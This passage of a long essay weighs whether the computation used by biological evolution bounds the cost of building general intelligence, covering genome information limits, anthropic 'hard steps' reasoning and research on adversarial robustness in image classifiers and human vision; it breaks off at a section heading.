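Worden, a researcher at University College London who had published a much lower limit in 1995, calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. If a cell needs a chain of chemical reactions, each controlled by its own enzyme, one broken enzyme stops the whole chain. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. He thinks this applies even more to an eye or a brain, whose parts have to fit together.

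Worden's own limit applies to information expressed in the body or behaviour. A species in which half the animals have blue eyes and half brown gains one bit by becoming entirely blue-eyed. If each pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is less than about log2(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. This limit covers all the animal's traits combined, and Worden expects the brain's share to be under one bit. He admits that his proof is not rigorous.

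MacKay's side has some support. In *Precision of adaptation*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins also concludes that sexual populations can take in far more information than asexual ones, provided each trait is encoded at many places in the genome. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general bound on how much information a population can gain per generation, and found that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly at each place. They note that many traits do depend on many genes with small effects.

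These results are easier to accept for adjusting a working organ than for inventing one. MacKay assumed only that small changes add up locally, which is plausible for making a limb slightly longer. Worden's objection applies when several new parts are useless until all are present. Evolution's timescale also suggests that MacKay's rate was not the normal one. In his model, a genome of 10^8 random bits would become perfect in about 20,000 generations, or 400,000 years at twenty years per generation, whereas nervous systems have been evolving for some 600 million years.

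If Worden is right, very little of the human brain's design is specifically human. Two million years is about 80,000 human generations, so at less than one bit per generation, the brain has gained under 80,000 bits in that time. That is less than 10 kilobytes, or under 2,000 words of plain text. Zador (2019) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *A critique of pure learning*, finding no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. So if evolution's computation produced a design for general intelligence, it had produced most of it before there were humans.

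### The cost of upkeep

According to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, most selection goes toward keeping existing genetic information intact, and mammals miscopy about one DNA base in every hundred million per generation. If selection can remove about one harmful error per genome per generation, it can maintain about 10^8 bases. Each base is one of four letters and so holds two bits, for a total of 2 × 10^8 bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about thirty times that many bases, so by this estimate most of it changes with little correction.

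Engineers can copy a program a billion times without an error, so they don't need to repeat whatever computation evolution used to stop brains from getting worse. Shulman and Bostrom's list leaves this out, though it may belong near the top.

### What did each bit cost?

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that everything selection built into humans had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases. At two bits each, that is 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's 400 megabytes would change the result by less than a factor of two. On Cotra's total, the average cost is

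10^41 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^9 bits) ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit

Evolution used about 7 million times as much computation per bit of the genome as it took to train PaLM, which used roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If only 2 × 10^8 bits are useful, the computation per useful bit rises to 5 × 10^32 FLOP.

This calculation understates how efficient selection was, because it divides the computation of every animal on Earth by the genome of one species. Most of that computation went into the evolution of worms, insects and other animals whose genomes hold information of their own. Suppose there are ten million animal species and each has a million bits found nowhere else. Selection then produced 10^13 bits, at 10^28 FLOP per bit. That is still about 4,000 times the computation used to train PaLM, but less than a thousandth of the first estimate.

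Nor does a high cost per bit show that the process was wasteful. The bits might have been hard to find.

### How much of a brain fits in a genome?

The genome is far too small to list the strength of every connection in a human brain. Zador calculated that it can't even list which neurons connect. Picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about half a million times the gigabyte he allows for the genome.

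The nematode *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The same method gives about 7 kilobytes for its wiring, which its genome can easily hold. A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of every connection, such as a rule for building a circuit that development repeats many times across the cortex. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

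Nobody knows what share of the human genome those rules take up. Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, cites estimates of 200 to 800 million bits, or 25 to 100 megabytes, for all the useful information in the genome. That information also specifies the rest of the body, although many genes serve several organs at once. So the inherited design of the brain probably takes less than 100 megabytes.

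That small design gives animals skills they don't have to learn. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador explains this by the advantage of being competent early. Suppose two species are equally capable as adults, but one performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adults or when the surroundings change too fast for instinct.

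The bottleneck may also have produced generality. A genome too small to hold a separate solution to every problem has to rely on rules that work in many places, and Zador notes that the parts of the cortex for sight and hearing have quite similar wiring. Genomes can be much larger (one lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a human), so he suspects that the limit is an advantage. This is the best reason to think that the search produced something worth the computation it took. But engineers could also make an AI system's inherited design small without repeating the search that produced the human genome.

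Zador and his colleagues have tried something like this with an algorithm that, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, compresses a neural network much as a genome might compress a brain. Without any training, the resulting networks recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems and did respectably at video games such as *Space Invaders*. The experiment shows that a short description can encode a good deal of skill, but finding that description may still take a lot of computation, since the researchers had to fit the compressed rules before the networks could do without training.

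### A short design can be hard to find

Even if the brain's design is small, it could still be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 16 bytes, but if the only way to find it is to try every possibility, the search takes about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses on average. At 600 arithmetic steps per guess, that is about 10^41 FLOP, as much as Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used.

If a lock clicks each time one more bit of a 128-bit key is right, finding the key takes at most 128 guesses. So the length of the answer matters far less than whether partial answers are rewarded.

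Raj turned this into a formula. Let C be the number of bits in the smallest program that can learn what a human learns, and let R be the number of bits that may have to change together before the program gets any better. Each round of the search tries all 2^R combinations, keeps the best and so fixes R bits. That takes C/R rounds. Testing a program takes longer as it grows, at a rate of κ per bit, and adding up the rounds gives

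cost ≈ ½ × 2^R × κ × C²/R

Doubling the program's size only quadruples the total testing time, but every extra bit in R nearly doubles it. Raj's example uses a program of 400 million bits that takes 25 years to test at full size, with R set at 30. Testing would take 1.7 × 10^17 years in total, or 170 million years if a billion candidates were tested at once. At 10^15 FLOP/s for each candidate, that would be about 5 × 10^39 FLOP, a twentieth of Cotra's total.

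Raj chose R = 30 to make the number of combinations equal to the number of candidates, so the agreement is not evidence for either number. With R = 10 the search would take about 350,000 times less computation, and with R = 50 about 600,000 times more. We can roughly estimate C from the size of the genome, but not R, and whether the search is practical depends on R.

R need not be the same throughout, either. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which intelligence has an easy part, which selection can improve step by step, and a hard part, which appeared all at once by luck. The hard part contains most of the design's Levin-Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that accounts for both a program's length and its running time. On this model, an engineer could reproduce nearly all of evolution's progress with little computation and still be unable to find the hard part.

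The small size of the genome doesn't prove that general intelligence is easy to find or that it is hard. The argument that it is hard also assumes that engineers can only guess at the design, when they can study brains that already work.

### Was it brute force?

Baum's count of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures limits how much blind guessing evolution can have done. That many random guesses could find about 100 to 133 bits that all had to be right at once, and the useful part of the genome holds at least a million times as many bits. Baum concluded that evolution could not have relied on brute force, which is convincing for the design as a whole. Almost all of it must have come in steps small enough for selection to favor.

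His count doesn't rule out one or two very difficult steps of, say, 60 or 80 bits. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that he considered only the Earth. If life arose on a vast number of planets, a few could get through steps that we wouldn't expect the population of any single planet to get through.

Baum thought that the genome had become a good tool for searching. Because an animal's DNA contains rules for growing parts, a single mutation can lengthen a leg along with its bones, muscles and nerves, and the animal may still walk. This makes useful changes easier to find. But some of this organisation is older than nervous systems, so an estimate that starts a billion years ago leaves out the computation that produced it. A programmer repeating the search from that point would have to supply an equally good way of describing animals.

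Others who object to the term "brute force" accept that evolution was very inefficient, but worry about what would be lost by removing the inefficiency. Evolution varied bodies, senses, ways of growing and relations between species all at once. Simulating all of that would take an enormous amount of computation, but a simpler simulation might leave out the kind of variation that mattered. If Anyone Builds It concedes in a footnote that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, the much faster method developers use to train neural networks. This is because selection tries out whole new ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed structure. The usual answer is that evolution managed all this without understanding anything, so people who can notice a dead end should need far fewer attempts.

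A bolder argument, made in 2025, is that evolution is neither dumb nor slow. On this view, evolution is a physical process that acts on anything that copies itself, so nobody can replace it with a better algorithm. Its variations aren't all random, since bacteria take up working DNA from other bacteria. Evolution among AI systems could also be very fast, because computer code can spread around the world in seconds. The point about bacteria counts against treating evolution as blind trial and error. The other points are about what might happen once AI systems exist and copy themselves. An engineer trying to build the first such system can use a different search method, even if evolution is unavoidable afterwards.

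## Could Earth's evolution have been unusually lucky?

Every estimate of evolution's computation is based on one planet, where evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution fails to do this on most planets with life, anyone repeating it should expect to need more computation than Earth used. For example, if it succeeds on one planet in a thousand, an engineer would need a thousand runs on average. At Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP per run, that is 10^44 FLOP.

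Anyone who asks how often evolution produces intelligence must live on a planet where it did, so we can't infer the rate from our own existence. This is an observation selection effect. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it isn't that hard.

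Shulman and Bostrom call their extreme case Hard Intelligence, where workable designs are so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason, other things equal, to favour hypotheses with many observers.

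Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely. All of the people created after heads are in those rooms, but only 1 percent of those created after tails are, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. On SIA, tails starts out a hundred times more likely because it creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number cancels that out, so heads and tails become equally likely.

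Suppose the universe has ten million planets with life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely beforehand. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence arises on one in ten of these planets, which makes a million civilizations. On the rare hypothesis, it arises on one in a million, which makes ten.

If the reference class is evolved civilizations, SSA leaves the odds even, because under either hypothesis every civilization finds that it evolved. SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the easy hypothesis by 100,000, because that hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many civilizations (assuming they are about equally populous). The rare hypothesis then has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

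The expected computation depends heavily on these odds. With even odds, the average number of Earths needed for one success is about 500,000, which raises Cotra's figure to 5 × 10^46 FLOP. With SIA's odds, the average is about 20, which raises it to only 2 × 10^42 FLOP.

The disagreement depends on the universe being large. If only one planet had life, the probability of observers existing would be one in ten on the easy hypothesis and one in a million on the rare one, so their existence would favour the easy hypothesis by 100,000 to one under SSA too. But if there are enough planets for intelligence to evolve somewhere on either hypothesis, the existence of observers does not favour the easy one under SSA.

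SIA would almost settle the matter against Hard Intelligence. Someone who accepts SIA should think Hard Intelligence wildly improbable even if all the other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom say that such a person should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA also turns even the slightest initial suspicion that there are infinitely many observers like us into certainty. People who dislike drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence have reason to look at what happened on Earth.

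SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what people see, namely a civilization that took 4.5 billion years to appear and a sky without visible aliens. It therefore doesn't favour intelligence evolving as easily as possible, because if intelligence usually appeared early, or usually spread between the stars, few observers would see these things. Shulman and Bostrom also consider simulated observers, who could vastly outnumber evolved ones. With simulated observers included, they think SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not with anything like one planet in 10^1000.

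### Clever animals on other branches

On SSA, the useful evidence comes from facts that could have been different without preventing observers from existing. A civilization must have had intelligent ancestors, but it could easily have evolved on a planet where octopuses were unintelligent. So if complex learning and problem-solving had needed extraordinary luck, they should have evolved only in the human line.

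Abilities such as tool use evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools and communicate by sight. The line leading to crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and pass the mirror test for self-recognition. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the non-human great apes.

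Shulman sees three ways to explain this. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist. The last stretch, from crows or chimpanzees to humans, may be the hard part. Or the worm may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, which all its descendants inherited.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Evolution might also have been lucky in something much less visible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Intelligence may also depend on something equally obscure that was inherited from a common ancestor.

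The absence of any other living species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stretch, from animal to human-level intelligence, is hard. The first species to become the dominant tool-user may have kept others out of that niche. Humans now occupy it, and all the other hominins, including the Neanderthals, are extinct. A better reason to doubt that the last stretch is easy is that animal intelligence may not scale. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can easily turn one into a general intelligence, and an octopus's brain could be a similar dead end.

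One reader of the paper suggested that the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs was a more recent piece of shared luck. Judging by some fairly old charts, relative brain size stagnated throughout that age and began to rise only after the extinction. If the extinction was necessary for that rise, ravens, elephants and humans all benefited from it, though it is less clear that octopuses did. An engineer re-running evolution could avoid relying on this luck by leaving out the dinosaurs.

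### Locks and hard steps

The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) pointed out a coincidence between the roughly 5 billion years that intelligent observers took to appear on Earth and the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years. We don't know how long evolution would take on average to produce such observers if nothing cut it short. That time has no obvious connection with the physics of stars, so it would be odd if it happened to be close to a star's lifetime.

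The time intelligence typically takes to evolve is therefore probably either much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Carter argued that if it were much shorter, people should have found themselves on a young Earth. So it is probably much longer, and most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth.

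Carter's explanation was that evolution had to get through one or more hard steps. A hard step is an essential change that would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared these steps to locks. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and others hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. The expected times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the successful attempt Hanson gives, they take 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours.

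The three hardest locks took about equally long, although their usual times differ by a factor of a hundred. A run in which the last lock took its usual 100 hours would have failed and gone unreported. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would typically take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful run. The time left over at the end also averages roughly the same.

This puts a limit on the number of hard steps. The chance of completing n of them by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. So among planets that complete them before time T, when they become uninhabitable, the share that finish by time t is

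(t/T)^n

The Earth is 4.54 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so t/T is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 percent of successful planets would have finished at least as early as the Earth did. That share falls to about 22 percent with seven steps (Hanson calculated 21), just over 1 percent with twenty, and less than one in a billion with a hundred. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought the Earth had another five billion years. He revisited the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

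The limit applies to the number of steps, not their difficulty. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same timing as one with odds of 1 in 10, so Hard Intelligence remains possible if the difficulty is concentrated in a few steps.

Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, but the human and chimpanzee lines split only about 6 million years ago. With five hard steps, a given gap between them has about a 1 in 200 chance of being that short. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split. One could have happened if its prerequisites were in place long before, so that many earlier animals had a chance to take the step and didn't.

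Early hard steps matter much less to engineers, who already have computers and do not need to evolve cells. Cotra's anchor begins with nervous systems, so even if Earth was lucky to evolve the genetic code or photosynthesis, that luck doesn't make her figure too low for engineers.

Timing can't rule out every kind of luck, though. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't be extended to human level, and whichever form comes first prevents others from taking hold. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, while those that did would look just like Earth. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this possibility in a footnote, and it seems the most serious gap in the argument from timing.

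They conclude that under SIA, the selection effect hardly threatens the evolutionary argument. Under SSA, the evidence is mixed and only moderately weakens the objection. Clever animals and the scarcity of recent hard steps suggest that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve after the first nervous systems, while Carter's argument suggests that it was not very easy to evolve either.

### Were the steps hard at all?

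Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They examined the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Their spacing fits Carter's model rather well. The gaps average 840 million years, and the longest are only two or three times the shortest.

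But the main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for that. Whatever comes first may prevent the step from happening again. For example, early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Or a step may have happened several times, with only one lineage surviving.

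The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily the evidence that an evolutionary event happened twice could disappear. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second case.

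Mills and colleagues also explain why humans came so late without assuming they were improbable. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need even more. The late rise in oxygen is therefore a reason for a long delay, although Carter had written that it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for one.

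This weakens his case for rarity. If intelligence had to wait for breathable air, we can infer little from its late arrival about how hard brains are to evolve, and a programmer wouldn't have to wait. The delay is also consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's limit, because time spent waiting for oxygen leaves less time for hard steps.

Intelligence could still be rare. Mills and colleagues say they haven't refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely. If it wasn't, Earth was still lucky, but in its geology rather than its biology. The team proposes looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other Earth-like planets, where such atmospheres should be common if the alternative is right. The results would be good evidence about photosynthesis and geology, but they wouldn't show whether animals that breathe the oxygen tend to become intelligent.

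### How large a correction?

In the discussion thread *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil worried that luck might make the evolutionary upper limit worthless. The obvious correction is to divide the computation evolution used on Earth by the probability that this much computation is enough to produce general intelligence. Nobody knows that probability, and in an infinite universe it could be arbitrarily small.

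John Schulman (not Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author) replied that this overcorrects. Many separate searches are much less useful than one long search with the same total computation, because the long search can build on its earlier findings. If Earth was the luckiest of a million planets, one long search on a single planet might get as far with much less than a million times the computation Earth's evolution used.

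Erdil then put numbers on the idea, using Hanson's model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand through space and take over what they reach:

1. On Hanson's estimate, such civilizations start about a billion light years apart. A region of that size has around 10^20 planets, so each planet has about a 10^-20 chance of producing one in 10 billion years.
2. With N hard steps, the chance grows as the Nth power of the time available.
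3. Raising the chance from 10^-20 to roughly even therefore takes 10^(20/N) times as long, and about that many times the computation.

According to Erdil, Hanson estimated N at around ten. That gives a factor of only 100 and raises Cotra's figure to 10^43 FLOP. With two hard steps the factor is 10^10, and with one it is 10^20. More hard steps mean a smaller correction because the extra time makes each step more likely.

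Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor anywhere from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. They give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. The formula gives a correction of 6.7 orders of magnitude for three steps, 3.3 for six and 1.7 for twelve, so six orders of magnitude is close to the pessimistic end. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this figure is only as good as Hanson's model.

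The correction may be far too large for an engineer. The 10^-20 covers all the luck needed to get from a bare planet to a civilization that spreads through space, including the origin of life, and she can skip much of that. But the correction could also be too small, because it assumes that extra time always helps. If the first nervous systems on most planets cannot lead to general intelligence, simulating one of those planets for longer won't help. She would have to start again, perhaps a great many times, and would lose the reduction in computation that comes from running one long search.

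Erdil has also argued that no correction for luck may be needed. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last 10 million years, and the last hard step came around 300 million years ago, as even spacing between hard steps would suggest, then luck played no part in those abilities. This is hard to reconcile with Zador's view that human brains use no basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If Zador is right, most of the design is much older than 10 million years, and luck could have played a part before the octopus and human lineages split.

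Luck that early would be a serious problem for someone evolving brains from scratch, but less so for engineers who start from what biologists know about working nervous systems, because Shulman notes that simple animals' nervous systems are comparatively easy to dissect and study.

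## Did evolution make brains robust against adversaries?

According to the pessimistic argument, evolution's computation produced robustness that engineers can't get with little computation. The best example is adversarial robustness, because animals evolve among other animals that benefit from their mistakes. A moth that looks like bark survives because birds overlook it, and a bird that can spot the moth eats better. If hundreds of millions of years of such competition made brains very hard to fool, engineers may need a great deal of computation to match them.

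### Coevolution as adversarial training

Engineers already run a small version of this contest. An image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures, and an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains how attackers do this. To train a network, developers calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each connection would affect the error. An attacker calculates the gradient for each pixel instead, then very slightly brightens or darkens each one, whichever increases the error. People often can't see the difference, but the network may give the wrong label with high confidence.

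The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program alters pictures to fool the network throughout its training, and the network learns the correct labels for them. As the network improves, the program has to find new attacks. Coevolution is similar, since predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, keep adapting to each other.

Rare mistakes also matter when they are fatal. Suppose an animal makes ten decisions a day for 1,000 days, and any mistake kills it. If it gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, its chance of surviving is about 1 in 22,000, even though 99.9 percent accuracy would be excellent for an image classifier. If it gets one in 100,000 wrong, its chance of surviving is about 90 percent.

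Natural selection depends on the average number of offspring, not on the worst case, so a weakness has no effect on selection until an opponent finds it, and little effect if opponents seldom exploit it. Animals can also avoid fatal mistakes without perceiving accurately. A sparrow that flees from every large shadow loses some feeding time, but it doesn't have to be good at telling hawks from pigeons. Coevolution should therefore protect animals only against attacks that opponents actually make, and only where those attacks noticeably reduce the number of offspring.

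### Average error and worst-case error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define two kinds of error. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's answer. Then

average error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

worst-case error = P[f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within ε of x]

Here ε is the most an attacker may change any one pixel, and the loss measures how wrong an answer is. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, while adversarial training reduces the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause on each picture within this limit.

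A classifier can have a very low average error and a very high worst-case error if nearly every picture is close to one that it gets wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment with points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. A network trained on a million points to identify which sphere a point was on classified 10 million test points without an error. Yet it had learned a boundary of the wrong shape, and it would still assign some points on each sphere to the other.

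Having many dimensions helps the attacker because small changes add up. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a simple classifier might add them together, counting some as positive and others as negative. If random noise changes each value by ε in either direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 388ε, since 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the total by 150,528ε.

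### What should robustness cost in theory?

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a simple model, robustness requires more data. Each example is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. The classes have opposite averages, and the random variation in each number can be much larger than the difference between the classes. Because d is large, a learner that has seen only one labelled example can still classify new ones with at most 1 percent error. To withstand an attacker who can change every number by ε, it needs about

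n ≈ ε²√d

examples, ignoring constants and a logarithm. With far fewer, its worst-case error is close to 50 percent, no better than always giving the same answer. This holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses. The learner's estimate of the difference between the classes contains a small mistake in each number, and an attacker can exploit all of these mistakes at once.

For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires about √d times as much data, or roughly 390 times as much for a picture of 150,528 values. But this depends on the type of data. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness too. Schmidt and colleagues found the same contrast in real pictures. Networks reached about 90 percent accuracy under attack on handwritten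 digits, which are almost black and white, but only 47 percent on new colour photographs, even though they had learned to resist nearly all attacks on the photographs used in training.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split worst-case error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, meaning that the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Unlabelled pictures can teach stability because you can check whether an answer has changed without knowing the correct one. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models, more data widens the gap between robust and ordinary learners' errors on unaltered examples, at least for a while.

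Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small, a slight alteration can't change the answer much. They proved that a model with p parameters (adjustable numbers) that closely fits n examples of d values each must have

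L ≥ √(nd/p), approximately

A model can usually fit n examples, each with d dimensions, using about n parameters. But then its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, is at least about √d. Bringing L down to about 1 takes around nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof combines two estimates. A smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs, so its chance of matching n partly random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

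This relies on several assumptions. The labels must contain some randomness, and the model must fit them closely enough to fit part of that randomness too. Its output must change smoothly with its parameters, whose values can't be astronomically large. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions are nearly constant on most of them, as they are for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that without isoperimetry, the standard inequality does not depend on how smooth the function is, so the argument no longer works. Developers can also avoid the result by stopping training before the model starts to fit the randomness.

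Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters a model would need to be robust on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. They call the estimate highly speculative, since they had to guess that the pictures vary in about a hundredth as many dimensions as they have colour values. On that guess, a robust model would need at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10^8 to 10^9.

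These results suggest that robustness takes much less extra computation than the pessimist's argument requires. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of examples. If robust vision took 1,000 times as many parameters and 390 times as many examples, it would take about 400,000 times as much computation, not counting the computation for the attacks. That is less than six orders of magnitude, whereas Cotra's evolution anchor is about seventeen orders of magnitude above the training compute of PaLM. But this estimate combines results from two different models, and both results concern small changes to an input. Robustness to lies, traps or clever arguments could take more computation.

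The theorems also don't guarantee that larger models and more data will be enough outside these simple settings. In a 2018 exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with large enough models and enough data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thought that no feasible amount of computing power would remove all the weaknesses that a powerful intelligence could find. The essay cautiously favours Christiano, mostly because of an experiment on human vision.

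### Can pictures made to fool machines also fool people?

Attackers can't calculate the gradient of a human brain, so researchers first tried pictures designed to fool machines. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurred pictures as the eye does. They changed each colour value by up to 32 levels on a scale of 255, a visible change. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

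Most participants made more mistakes on the altered pictures. In the cat and dog trials, 29 of 35 were less accurate than on the originals. To check whether the alterations had only made the pictures harder to see, the researchers added each alteration upside down. The upside-down versions hardly affected the networks, and 22 of the 35 people did better with them than with the upright ones. In another test, neither of the two possible answers was correct. For example, people who saw an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks chose "dog" more often than chance.

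With unlimited time, people generally recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to work, may correct the mistake, or that people may remain just as vulnerable, but to different alterations from the ones that fool these networks.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The original might show an omelette, so neither choice was obviously right. With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the version the attack was designed to favor on 52 percent of trials, where chance would be 50 percent. A network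 the researchers hadn't used to create the attack chose that version on 85 percent.

The effect on people is real but tiny. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants what was in a picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. The experiments show that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but human vision resists these attacks far better than ordinary networks do.

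Other evidence that people see what machines see is weaker. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often predict the label a machine would give a strange image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement fell to near chance when experimenters controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. Even if people can guess a machine's label, the image may not have fooled them.

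Alterations designed with adversarially trained networks had much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. With the largest changes tested, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed a change to produce a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

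A typical colour value changed by about 20 levels in these pictures, and the total change was less than a quarter of the usual difference between two ImageNet photographs. That may still have been enough to draw parts of another animal, in which case people who answered "cat" were partly right. Guo, Lee and colleagues had pointed out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) that pasting an object into a picture can fool people with a smaller change than this. Blending in a photograph of the target animal didn't work for Gaziv and colleagues, so the changes their networks found were unusually efficient, but that doesn't show that the viewers' brains had made a mistake.

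The same problem affects tests of machines. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), which defends one type of robust network against its critics, reports that small alterations that fooled the network also "not infrequently" changed what people saw. Benchmarks count each of these as a machine failure because their designers assume that changes of up to 8 levels never alter what a person sees.

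### Recordings from a monkey's brain

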